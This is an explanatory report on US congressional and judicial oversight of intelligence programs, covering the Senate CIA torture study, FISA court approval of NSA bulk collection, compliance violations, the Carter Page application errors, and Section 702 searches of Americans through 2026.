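In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, had 92 interrogation tapes destroyed. Senator Carl Levin had been proposing an independent commission on the treatment of detainees, and according to the Senate study, his proposal revived interest within the CIA in destroying the tapes. The New York Times reported the destruction in December 2007. A special prosecutor investigated but brought no charges over it.

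The loss of the tapes led to the most thorough investigation an intelligence committee has conducted. Hayden assured the Senate committee that officers' cables from the prisons described the interrogations adequately, and he agreed to let its staff read them. Two staff members spent many months reading the cables. They reported in early 2009 that the interrogations were much worse than the CIA had told the committee, and on March 5 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole program, according to a statement by its chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, carried by ENEWSPF (2014).

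The bipartisan agreement did not last. In August 2009 the Attorney General expanded a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, which made CIA employees unwilling to speak to the committee. The Republicans withdrew from the study, and Democratic staff continued without conducting their own interviews. They relied on documents, including transcripts and summaries of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and others.

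The staff worked in a building the CIA controlled, on a computer network the CIA had set up for them. Contractors for the agency read each document before releasing it, which accounted for much of the study's $40 million cost. The committee received about 6.3 million pages, according to KEYT, but the White House withheld about 9,400 documents that might be covered by executive privilege.

Staff slowly reconstructed what had happened to each prisoner from cables, emails and other internal records, then compared this with what the CIA had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. They also traced where the information had really come from in 20 prominent cases in which the CIA said its techniques had produced valuable intelligence.

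Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, told the Senate that the full study had 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes. It remains classified. The public received a summary of about 500 pages on December 9, 2014, more than twelve years after the interrogations began. Its main findings were:

- The CIA had held at least 119 people, although it had told Congress that the number was below 100. At least 26 of them did not meet the agency's own legal standard for detention.
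- Interrogations and prison conditions were much harsher than the CIA had said. It waterboarded one prisoner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, 183 times.
- The techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information, and all 20 of the CIA's examples were wrong in some fundamental respect.
- The agency had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department, and had impeded its own inspector general.

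Obama had ended the program by executive order in January 2009. In 2015 Congress passed a law limiting all government interrogators to the methods in the Army field manual, so a later president could not bring the techniques back by order alone.

### The rebuttals

CIA director John Brennan acknowledged that the program had shortcomings and that the agency had made mistakes, especially early on. But he said that interrogations of these prisoners had produced intelligence that "helped thwart attack plans, capture terrorists, and save lives". Time reported that the agency disputed the committee's conclusions in all but two of the 20 cases. The agency also denied that it had systematically misled Congress.

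Six of the committee's seven Republicans signed a dissent. They had "no doubt" that the detention program had saved lives, and they objected that the Democratic staff had interviewed none of the people involved. In a passage in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they recalled that Brennan had once called the study a "prosecutor's brief".

The lack of interviews is a weakness. Cables can show when the CIA learned a fact, but officers might have explained why they thought it mattered or why a prisoner had started to talk. Brennan's defense is also narrow, because he said no one could know whether the harsh techniques themselves had produced the useful information. The findings on oversight depend less on this argument, because the staff could compare statements to Congress with the CIA's internal records from the same period, and later interviews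 would not change either.

### The CIA searches the staff's computers

While reading the CIA's files, committee staff found internal summaries that the agency had prepared for Leon Panetta when he was director. Feinstein said they matched the study's findings on points the CIA was now disputing. The agency believed the staff were never meant to have them. To find out how the staff had got them, CIA employees searched the Senate staff's section of the network in January 2014. An agency lawyer then asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff.

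Feinstein described the search on the Senate floor in March and said it might have violated the Constitution. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers. In July the agency's inspector general contradicted him, and he apologized to Feinstein. According to Unredacted's *CIA IG Report Shows Agency Spied on Senate Staff After All* (2014), two lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and the complaint against the Senate staff had rested on inaccurate information. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) also records that the Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation.

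A review board appointed by Brennan then cleared all five employees. In the CIA's *Redacted December 2014 Agency Accountability Board Report* (2014), the board set aside the inspector general's conclusion, reasoning that the network had no clear rules and that the employees had acted reasonably in response to a possible security breach. The dispute about rules arose because the committee was working on the CIA's premises with the CIA's equipment, whereas the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had kept its secret papers in its own vaults, under its own guard.

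### Was congressional oversight "dysfunctional"?

The two programs reached Congress and the public in similar ways.

| | NSA surveillance | CIA interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2001 | August 2002 |
| Committee leaders told | October 2001 | September 2002 |
| First press exposure | December 2005 | December 2002 (methods); November 2005 (prisons) |
| Full committees told | May 2006 | September 2006 |
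| Detailed official account published | July 2009 | December 2014 |

In July 2004, while most of this was still secret, the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional". It proposed either a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber that would both authorize and fund intelligence. Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* (2005) described how Congress resisted. The Senate ended term limits for members of its intelligence committee and voted to create an appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, but it never set up the subcommittee.

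Some people thought the commission was too harsh. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that dividing the work among several committees lets more members see secret activities, and that rule changes since 2001 have strengthened the intelligence committees. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) also counts congressional oversight among the areas that changed significantly, although the committee is not neutral on the subject.

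The commission mainly asked why the government had failed to prevent an attack, and its remedies fit these two programs less well. A committee that controlled the CIA's money would have had more influence over the agency, but the White House would still have chosen which committee members to tell. By June 2002, the White House had told two senior Senate appropriators, Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, about the NSA program, which would cost about $146 million over five years.

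Zegart puts more weight on weak electoral incentives and limited expertise. Rockefeller's letter fits this account well, since he knew he did not understand the technology or the law. However, the briefing rules excluded committee staff who could have helped him.

The interrogation study is harder to reconcile with Zegart's argument. Senators and staff spent more than five years on it, mostly in secret, with little to gain from voters. They began only after a newspaper reported that the CIA had destroyed evidence, which suggests she is right about what usually gets Congress to act. But once staff had the documents and years to study them, they found a great deal.

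### The case for small briefings

Supporters of restricted briefings argue that briefing fewer people reduces leaks, which protects operations and reassures foreign partners. They add that the leaders who do attend can still restrain a President by objecting privately or by working against the program's funding. The prospect of briefing the opposing party's leaders may also deter officials from the worst plans.

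Some evidence supports the second argument. In 2004 the White House scaled back a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's elections after Pelosi and other members objected, according to press reports at the time. That was a single proposal that a politician could easily understand and oppose. But judging Stellar Wind required technical and legal help, and the CIA had started its interrogations before the leaders heard about them.

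The argument about leaks is weaker for the NSA program. More than 500 people had clearance for it by June 2002, and only about six of them were members of Congress. Clearing the rest of the two intelligence committees would have added about thirty people. By January 2007, the number of people cleared had passed 3,000. When Congress revised the notice law in 1991, it said that it expected a President who limited notice to a few leaders to restrict knowledge within the executive branch just as tightly.

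Restricted briefings also gave the executive some political protection. Once the programs became public, officials could say that leaders of both parties had known about them and not stopped them. The leaders had no notes or witnesses of their own to prove otherwise.

In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to take control of these briefings. Its bill would have removed the Gang of Eight provision and let each committee decide how to limit access to sensitive information. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and in 2010 the House accepted the Senate's milder changes, which still let the President decide when to limit notice.

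## 1978–2015: The FISA court moves from single warrants to whole programs

The court that President Bush bypassed in 2001 was part of Congress's response to the Church Committee. Presidents had been approving national security wiretaps on their own, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, required officials to get a judge's approval first. For 26 years the judges ruled on one target at a time. In 2004 the government began asking them to approve whole programs, which Congress had not designed the court to do.

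### How the court handles a single target

The Chief Justice chooses the court's members from sitting federal district judges. The court had seven judges at first, and Congress raised the number to eleven in 2001. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, they serve part time for up to seven years and must come from at least seven judicial circuits. The Senate has already confirmed each of them as a district judge, but nobody reviews the Chief Justice's selection. In 2013, ten of the eleven were Republican appointees to the bench.

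According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), an application must name or describe the target and state under oath why the government suspects them, what it hopes to learn and how long it wants to listen. It must also include minimization procedures, which limit what agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power (a term that includes terrorist groups) or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the phone line or account the government wants to monitor. For an ordinary criminal wiretap, the judge must instead find probable cause to believe that somebody is committing a crime.

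If the FBI suspects an engineer of passing secrets to a foreign government and wants to tap the engineer's phone, an agent swears to the facts, and Justice Department lawyers send the FISA court a draft application at least seven days before they want a ruling. One of the court's staff lawyers reads it, phones the department with questions and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge on duty that week can accept the draft, ask for more facts, shorten the surveillance, add conditions, call a hearing or indicate that the application will be refused. The department then either drops the request or files a final application, which the Attorney General must approve. Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described these steps in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

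No one represents the target at a FISA court hearing. The court hears only from a Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. Judges also hear only from the government when they consider ordinary search warrants, but a criminal defendant can usually read the warrant application later and challenge it. In the FISA court's first 37 years, no defendant got to read and challenge a FISA application this way. In 2014 a trial judge ordered the government to show its FISA application to a defendant's lawyers, who had security clearances, but an appeals court reversed the order. Most targets are never tried, so they never learn of the surveillance.

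A three-judge review court hears appeals, mostly from the government when it loses. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) counted only two decisions by the review court in its first 35 years. Congress receives yearly totals of applications and orders, and the Attorney General reports in more detail to the intelligence committees twice a year.

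### What the approval rate leaves out

In 2013 the government made 1,588 applications that included requests for electronic surveillance, and the court denied none of them. Critics often cite such figures when they call the court a rubber stamp.

Walton replied that the totals cover only final applications. The department often changes or abandons a draft after hearing that a judge would not approve it, and those cases do not appear as denials. When the court began counting, it found that its questions or decisions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters between July and September 2013. Walton also pointed out that judges almost never refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps, and that they turned down five of 13,593 from 2008 to 2012.

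Later figures that include drafts look similar. In 2023–2024, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received 637 applications for surveillance or searches. It denied 29 in full or in part and substantially modified another 135, or about 26 percent in total.

These numbers show that the judges do more than sign what they receive, but they do not measure how much the changes mattered. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that he doubted the court's resistance was as forceful as people might like. The statistics also count every order equally, whether it taps one engineer's phone or collects a phone company's records of nearly every call.

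### The first whole programs

In March 2004, a revolt at the Justice Department halted the NSA's bulk collection of internet records. To restart it, the government asked the FISA court to approve a whole program for the first time. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly granted the request on July 14, 2004, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the privacy group EPIC. The NSA could again collect metadata, such as who had emailed whom, about huge numbers of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

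The request relied on a part of FISA written for pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials. Since 2001, Congress had required officials only to certify that the information was likely to be relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA argued that it needed everyone's records because it was looking for people it did not yet know about. Analysts would start from a suspect's account, called a seed, and list every account in contact with it, then every account in contact with those.

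Kollar-Kotelly accepted this argument in her opinion for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. She held that the law did not require a "tight fit" between the amount the NSA collected and the small part that would prove useful. She drew on cases in which the Supreme Court had allowed searches without individual suspicion, including one in which police had stopped 126 cars at a checkpoint and arrested two drunk drivers. She deferred to senior officials on whether the program was necessary and relied on strict limits on its use. Analysts could search from a seed only if specific facts gave them a reasonable suspicion that the seed was linked to terrorism. She warned that her decision was not a precedent for collecting the contents of messages in bulk.

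In May 2006 the court approved a similar program for telephone records, which the NSA had been collecting on the President's orders since late 2001. This time the government used Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Every day, certain phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records, which included the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what anyone said. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, analysts could follow contacts three steps from a starting number. If everyone in the chain had been in touch with 100 different numbers, one search could reach about a million people.

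In 2008 Congress wrote the approval of whole programs into law. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence gave the court yearly rules for choosing foreign targets abroad and for handling any American messages the agencies picked up along the way. The court checked the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but it did not rule on individual targets. (Section 702 expired in June 2026, although, as the Congressional Research Service explains, surveillance could continue for a time under approvals already in force.)

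### Why every call was "relevant"

The FISA court did not explain in an opinion why Section 215 allowed bulk collection until August 2013, seven years after its first order. By then fourteen judges had issued orders renewing the program, according to the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013). Judge Claire Eagan set out the reasoning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013):

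1. The government does not have to prove that records are relevant. It has to show reasonable grounds to believe that they are.
2. Congress did not define "relevant", so the word has its ordinary meaning, and a record is relevant if it has some bearing on an investigation.
3. Terrorists use telephones, so records of their calls are somewhere in the companies' files.
4. Nobody can tell which records those are without first collecting all of them and then searching.
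5. All the records are therefore relevant, because investigators need the whole collection to find the part they want.

The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. A relevance test normally limits which records investigators may take. As Eagan read it, the test excluded almost nothing, because any large enough set of records might include a terrorist's.

Eagan thought other protections made up for the low standard. The court restricted searches of the data, and phone companies could challenge its orders. No company had ever done so, and they had little reason to, because the law shielded them from lawsuits if they complied in good faith and their customers did not know about the orders.

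On the constitutional question, Eagan relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 case in which police had recorded the numbers one robbery suspect dialed. The Supreme Court held that callers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in numbers they give to a phone company. Eagan reasoned that the same is true of millions of callers together.

She also argued that Congress had accepted this interpretation when it renewed Section 215 in 2011. Before the vote, the Justice Department had sent the intelligence committees a secret report stating that the orders covered "substantially all" of the companies' calls, and had offered to let every member read it. Eagan considered it unnecessary to ask how many members had read it. The House intelligence committee never shared the report with other members.

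### The phone-record violations of 2009

The court's rules require the government to report violations as soon as it discovers them, and the judges learned of the most serious ones from these reports.

On January 9, 2009, Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA about the phone records and then asked the agency to confirm how one of its tools worked. Six days later the department told the court that the NSA had been searching the records in violation of its orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*. The violations had begun with the court's first order in May 2006, two years and eight months earlier.

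The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its analysts. Every day it compared the list with incoming call records, although the court allowed searches only for numbers that met the suspicion standard. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, only 1,935 met that standard. The NSA had also described the list incorrectly in every report to the court since August 2006. The agency explained that some staff had thought the rules applied only to records already in its archive. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity".

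Much of the trouble came from people not understanding their own system, and the NSA admitted that no one had a complete technical understanding of it. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realizing it. The agency retrained them and changed the software, but two analysts later searched for another 280 numbers without checking them against the suspicion standard. An internal review then found a second automated tool that had been breaking the rules since 2006.

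Walton concluded that this part of the program's safeguards "has never functioned effectively". From March 2, 2009, the NSA needed the court's permission for each search, except when lives were in immediate danger, and it did not regain normal access until September. Walton still let the collection continue because officials had sworn that it was vital to national security. He doubted their evidence, which included 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations, and asked them for a better account of the program's value. He also wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the program.

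The NSA had been breaking the rules of the internet-records program for even longer. An internal NSA review finished in August 2009 found that virtually every record the program had produced since 2004 included data the court had not authorized. The court later let the program resume, and the NSA ended it in 2011. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the intelligence committee, had spent much of that year pressing officials for evidence that the program worked. They said officials could not provide any.

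### The 2011 ruling on internet collection

The NSA collected some messages as they crossed the internet. On May 2, 2011, while the court was reviewing that year's Section 702 rules, the government sent the judges a "clarification" that the agency's equipment could not always separate one email from others traveling with it. The NSA might collect the view of an entire inbox because one message mentioned a target. It had been doing this without the judges' knowledge since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008.

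Judge John Bates spent five months questioning the government about the problem. In response, the NSA examined a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million internet transactions it had collected this way in six months. It estimated that each year it collected 2,000 to 10,000 bundles containing at least one message sent entirely within the United States.

That estimate left out transactions with only one message, which the agency had not checked for domestic messages. When the court asked about them, the NSA replied that the rate should be no higher than in the bundles. It had found domestic messages in 10 of 5,081 bundles, or about 0.2 percent. Bates applied that rate to the roughly 11.9 million single-message transactions and estimated that about 23,000 were domestic in six months, or 46,000 a year. The government had reported the problem, but the court learned how large it might be by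 asking questions.

On October 3 Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He complained in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major program. The government had 30 days to fix the rules or stop, and met the deadline by restricting access to the material most likely to contain domestic messages. The public could not read the ruling until August 2013.

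Walton and Bates were demanding once they knew of a violation. But each of the three violations had lasted more than two and a half years, and each time the executive branch had noticed it first. The judges had lawyers to help them but no engineers or investigators who could examine the NSA's systems.

### Wyden's warnings and Clapper's answer

In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting call records from large phone companies. Officials would not confirm the story. The FISA court approved the program later that month without the public's knowledge, though the intelligence committees eventually learned of the approval.

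Wyden objected to the government's reading of Section 215 but could not describe it publicly. During the 2011 debate on renewing the law, he warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted it. He and Udall proposed an amendment criticizing secret interpretations of law, then withdrew it in return for a promise of committee hearings. The warning gave other senators little to act on, and the Senate passed the renewal 72 to 23.

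Wyden raised the program at a public hearing on March 12, 2013, asking James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question the day before, and they later invited him to correct his answer, but he let it stand. Unlike the House intelligence committee, which believed Oliver North in 1986 because it did not know the truth, Wyden and other members knew that Clapper's answer was false, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining why.

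On June 5, 2013, The Guardian revealed the phone program, using a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The program had collected phone records in bulk for more than eleven years, seven of them under the court's supervision. Clapper apologized later that month and called his answer "clearly erroneous". Prosecutors charged Snowden, who went to Russia, but did not charge Clapper.

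### Outsiders test the court's reasoning

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, might have examined the program earlier. Congress created it in its current form in 2007 to review counterterrorism programs, but all its seats were vacant from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office only days before the leak.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's phone records program. The board found that the records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that calling all of them "relevant" left the word without limits. It also found that the law covered records companies already had, not new ones supplied daily, and that it allowed the FBI to collect them, not the NSA. Two of the five members disagreed with the legal conclusion.

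The board, which had access to classified files, also answered Walton's question about the program's value. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a "concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board found no sign that officials had acted in bad faith.

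The leak also made it possible to challenge the program in an ordinary court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a case against Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. The order Snowden leaked was addressed to a Verizon company, so the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA had its records. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges rejected the argument that Congress had approved the government's interpretation by renewing the law, because the public and many members of Congress had not known about that interpretation. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional.

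Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. The act required the government to base requests for records on a specific term, such as a person or a phone number, and left the bulk records with the phone companies. The NSA ended its bulk collection that November.

Former FISA court judges had told the board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual targets, but would have liked to hear opposing arguments about new programs. The Act gave the court a pool of outside experts with security clearances, called amici curiae (friends of the court). When an application raises a novel or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one unless the judge finds that inappropriate. Officials must also review the court's significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as they can, or at least a summary.

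Both changes leave important choices to the people they were meant to check. Under the 2015 law, the judge decides whether a case needs an outside expert, and the expert cannot appeal if the government wins. The executive branch decides which parts of an opinion to black out. Still, a judge can no longer expect a new interpretation like the one behind the phone program to stay secret for seven years.

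### Did the checks work?

Jack Goldsmith, who had challenged Yoo's legal opinions from inside the Justice Department, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that the checks on the presidency after 2001 had worked well. Courts, Congress, inspectors general, government lawyers, reporters and human rights groups constantly watched the President, he wrote, and together they made the Bush administration change or abandon many of its early policies. Goldsmith thinks this is why President Obama kept so many of those that remained. Surveillance fits this account. Bush at first ignored the FISA court, but by 2008 judges were reviewing his programs and Congress had passed a law to govern them.

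Michael Glennon, a law professor and former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, drew the opposite lesson from the same continuity. His *National Security and Double Government* (2014) argued that policy changed little between Bush and Obama because neither fully controlled it. In his view, several hundred officials who run the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most of the decisions, while the President, Congress and the courts mainly give those decisions public legitimacy. Judges and legislators rarely have the time or expertise to overrule the officials, so they defer.

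Bates's ruling is evidence against Glennon's view that the court existed for show. Such a court would have had no reason to spend five months on a technical question, secretly reject part of a valuable program and force the NSA to change it. But Bates and Walton were mostly enforcing safeguards that the government itself had proposed. Glennon is more convincing on whether the law allowed the NSA to collect everyone's call records at all. Fourteen judges approved the program after hearing only from the government, and the first appeals court to hear both sides found it unlawful.

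Goldsmith can reply that the press, including reporting based on leaks, is one of the checks he describes. By that standard the system worked, since Congress ended the program within two years of Snowden's disclosures. This is a reasonable defense of American government as a whole, but a weaker defense of delegated oversight, because the judges and committee members cleared to know about the program had let it continue for years.

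## 2016–2026: Errors in FISA applications and untracked searches of Americans' messages

The 2015 reforms gave the FISA court outside experts for new legal questions, but in ordinary cases the judges still heard only from the government. In October 2016, the FBI got the court's permission to monitor Carter Page, an American energy consultant who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Three years later, an inspector general showed that the FBI had given the judges a misleading account of him. During the same period, FBI employees also broke the rules for searching the Section 702 data for Americans' messages.

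### What the FBI left out about Carter Page

The FBI suspected that Page was working with Russia. Four different judges approved surveillance of him, in October 2016 and in January, April and June 2017, so it lasted almost a year. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported that the applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first one.

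The FBI treated Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious. It did not tell the court that he had been an approved CIA contact from 2008 to 2013 and had told the CIA about some of those officers. It also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Democrats were paying for. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, who gave them good reason to doubt the reports. The last two applications called the source truthful and cooperative but did not mention that his account differed from Steele's. The FBI also left out Page's statement to one of its informants that he had never met Paul Manafort, the campaign chairman, which contradicted Steele's report that the two were working together.

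Before the last renewal, an agent asked whether Page had ever been a CIA source. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email from the CIA to say that Page had not been one. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 and received probation. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias motivated the decision to seek surveillance, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory.

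In February 2018, 16 months after the first application, the House intelligence committee's Republican majority released a memo criticizing the FBI's use of Steele's reports. The committee's Democrats answered with a memo defending the FBI, and the public could not tell who was right until Horowitz finished his investigation, 38 months after the surveillance began. He had access to the FBI's files and could question the people who had written the applications.

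The Justice Department then conceded that it had too little evidence for at least the last two orders, and the court demanded that the FBI explain how it would make future applications accurate. The judges could not have found the missing facts themselves, because those facts were in FBI and CIA files. Page could have told them about his dealings with the CIA, but the target of a FISA application does not see it.

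### A check of 29 more applications

Horowitz next examined whether the Page case was unusual. Since 2001 the FBI had required agents to keep a file for each application with documents supporting every factual statement. Horowitz's auditors chose 29 applications to monitor Americans, filed by eight field offices between 2014 and 2019, and compared the statements with the files. The FBI could not find four of the files. All of the other 25 applications contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, with an average of about 20 each and about 65 in the worst one.

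These counts, published in March 2020, show how carelessly agents had kept the files, but they are a poor measure of how often the FBI misled the court. A statement with no supporting document in the file could still be true, and the evidence might be in another file. The auditors also did not look for facts that agents had left out, and such omissions had been the main problem in the Page case.

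The Justice Department and the FBI reviewed the same applications and eventually reported 209 errors to the court. They considered only four material, meaning important enough to bear on the judge's decision. The head of the department's national security division said in 2020 that all 29 applications had still shown probable cause and that the results should inspire confidence. Horowitz disagreed. His final audit, in 2021, counted more than 400 failures to follow the documentation rule in the 29 applications, and about 180 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 other applications. He criticized officials for playing down the risk.

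The department may well be right that most of the errors were trivial, but it was judging the importance of mistakes in its own surveillance applications, and no defense lawyer could challenge its decisions.

### Searching for Americans in data about foreigners

Section 702 allowed the government to target only foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy news site anoni.net, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target wrote to an American, the government got the American's messages too. The FBI, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center could then, without a warrant, search the collected data for a particular American's name, phone number or email address.

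The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the standard for these searches. The searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid pulling up other material.

Civil liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant as well. They argue that the government would need a court order to monitor the American directly, so it should not be able to get the same messages by monitoring the other person. Intelligence agencies reply that they have already collected the messages lawfully and that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations. The FISA court has sided with the agencies, because it judges whether the program is reasonable as a whole and does not require a warrant for each search. In a ruling released in January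 2025, a federal trial judge in New York who had heard both sides decided that such searches ordinarily require a warrant, but she allowed the evidence in that case.

The FBI had trouble following even the existing standard. Around 2016, Justice Department lawyers who review the FBI's searches noticed a sharp rise in improper ones, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Some employees fundamentally misunderstood the rules. Others ran "batch jobs", which search for many people at once, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019, but the violations continued.

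The public learned the details mostly from court opinions and official reports released between 2021 and 2023. The Brennan Center for Justice, which wants a warrant requirement, says in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) that FBI employees improperly searched for protesters on the left and right, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An online encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, puts the number of improper searches between 2020 and early 2022 at more than 278,000.

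The court discussed the FBI's deficiencies in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022) but still renewed the program and approved its procedures. An inspector general's report, summarized in EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), found that FBI and Justice Department lawyers disagreed about basic definitions and communicated so poorly that they reported violations to the court late.

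### The 2024 law and the falling count

In April 2024 the House nearly added a warrant requirement, but the amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress instead passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the FBI's internal controls:

- An FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve a search for an American in advance, unless there is a threat to life or of serious injury.
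- The employee must write down the facts that justify the search.
- The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for elected officials, political organizations and the media, and political appointees may not take part in the decision.
- The FBI generally may not search solely for evidence of a crime.
- The Justice Department must audit every search that the FBI identifies as a search for an American, within 180 days.

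The FBI must also tell congressional leaders, and usually the member concerned, when it searches for information about a member of Congress. The audit requirement ended no later than April 20, 2026.

Some of these rules were already FBI policy, and most of the decline in the FBI's searches for Americans came before the law passed. The first five figures below are yearly estimates from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), as reprinted by the inspector general. The last comes from an FBI letter to Congress reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

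| Twelve months ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One investigation of foreign hackers, which ran searches in large batches, caused most of the 2021 peak in searches. That year the FBI also changed its software so that employees had to choose to include Section 702 data in an ordinary search, which had previously included it by default.

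The rate of recorded violations fell too. In a set of reviews that the court described in April 2024, about 4.2 percent of searches had not met the standard. By March 2025 the Justice Department had reported on 4,732 searches audited under the new law, of which 31, or 0.66 percent, had failed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded in October 2025 that the widespread abuse of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, but thought one year of data was too little to be sure it would last. Some officials worried that employees were now searching too little, which they blamed on the paperwork and the fear of losing access after a mistake, which employees called "FISA jail".

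### A search tool that kept no count

All of these figures depended on the FBI recording its searches. The Justice Department's auditors had no direct access to the FBI's systems. They worked from logs that the FBI sent them each week, so their audit did not cover searches missing from those logs.

The FBI's main system for Section 702 data had a filter that let users pick a case number or a monitored account, see a list of everyone who had communicated with it, and open the messages of anyone on the list. For example, the government might be monitoring a foreign arms dealer who has emailed an American lawyer. An agent who typed the lawyer's address into the search box would need a written justification and approval, and the search would later go to the auditors. With the filter, the agent could select the lawyer from the dealer's list of contacts and read the same emails without any of these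 steps.

Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in about August 2024, four months after the new law took effect. That September, while the government was still investigating, the FISA court ordered it to report further on whether using the filter counted as searching. In February 2025 the department reported that selecting a person from the list was a search, not just a way of sorting results, and it had the FBI turn the filter off. The lawyers lacked the past data needed to check whether those searches had followed the rules. The court described the episode in its March 2025 opinion, which also approved Section 702 surveillance for another year. The public could not read the opinion until September 2025.

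The problem recurred within a year. On March 17, 2026, the court renewed its approval in an opinion that is still classified, and the public learned about it from the New York Times on April 9 (The American Prospect, 2026). According to press reports summarized by the Brennan Center for Justice, the FBI had been using a similar filter, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had comparable tools. The judge reportedly ruled that using such a tool to look for an American counts as a search, and the administration planned to appeal, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026).

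### How much of the decline is real?

The government says the reforms are working. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet published eight days after the classified ruling, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent. That rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans and the Justice Department then reviewed, so it cannot include searches the FBI never logged.

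Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, offered a better defense in CyberScoop, arguing that the filter only narrowed material that employees had already found lawfully, so most of its uses would probably have met the standard. He also noted that the inspector general and the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) accepted that searches had fallen dramatically. The board's 2026 report credits advance approval with helping to reduce violations.

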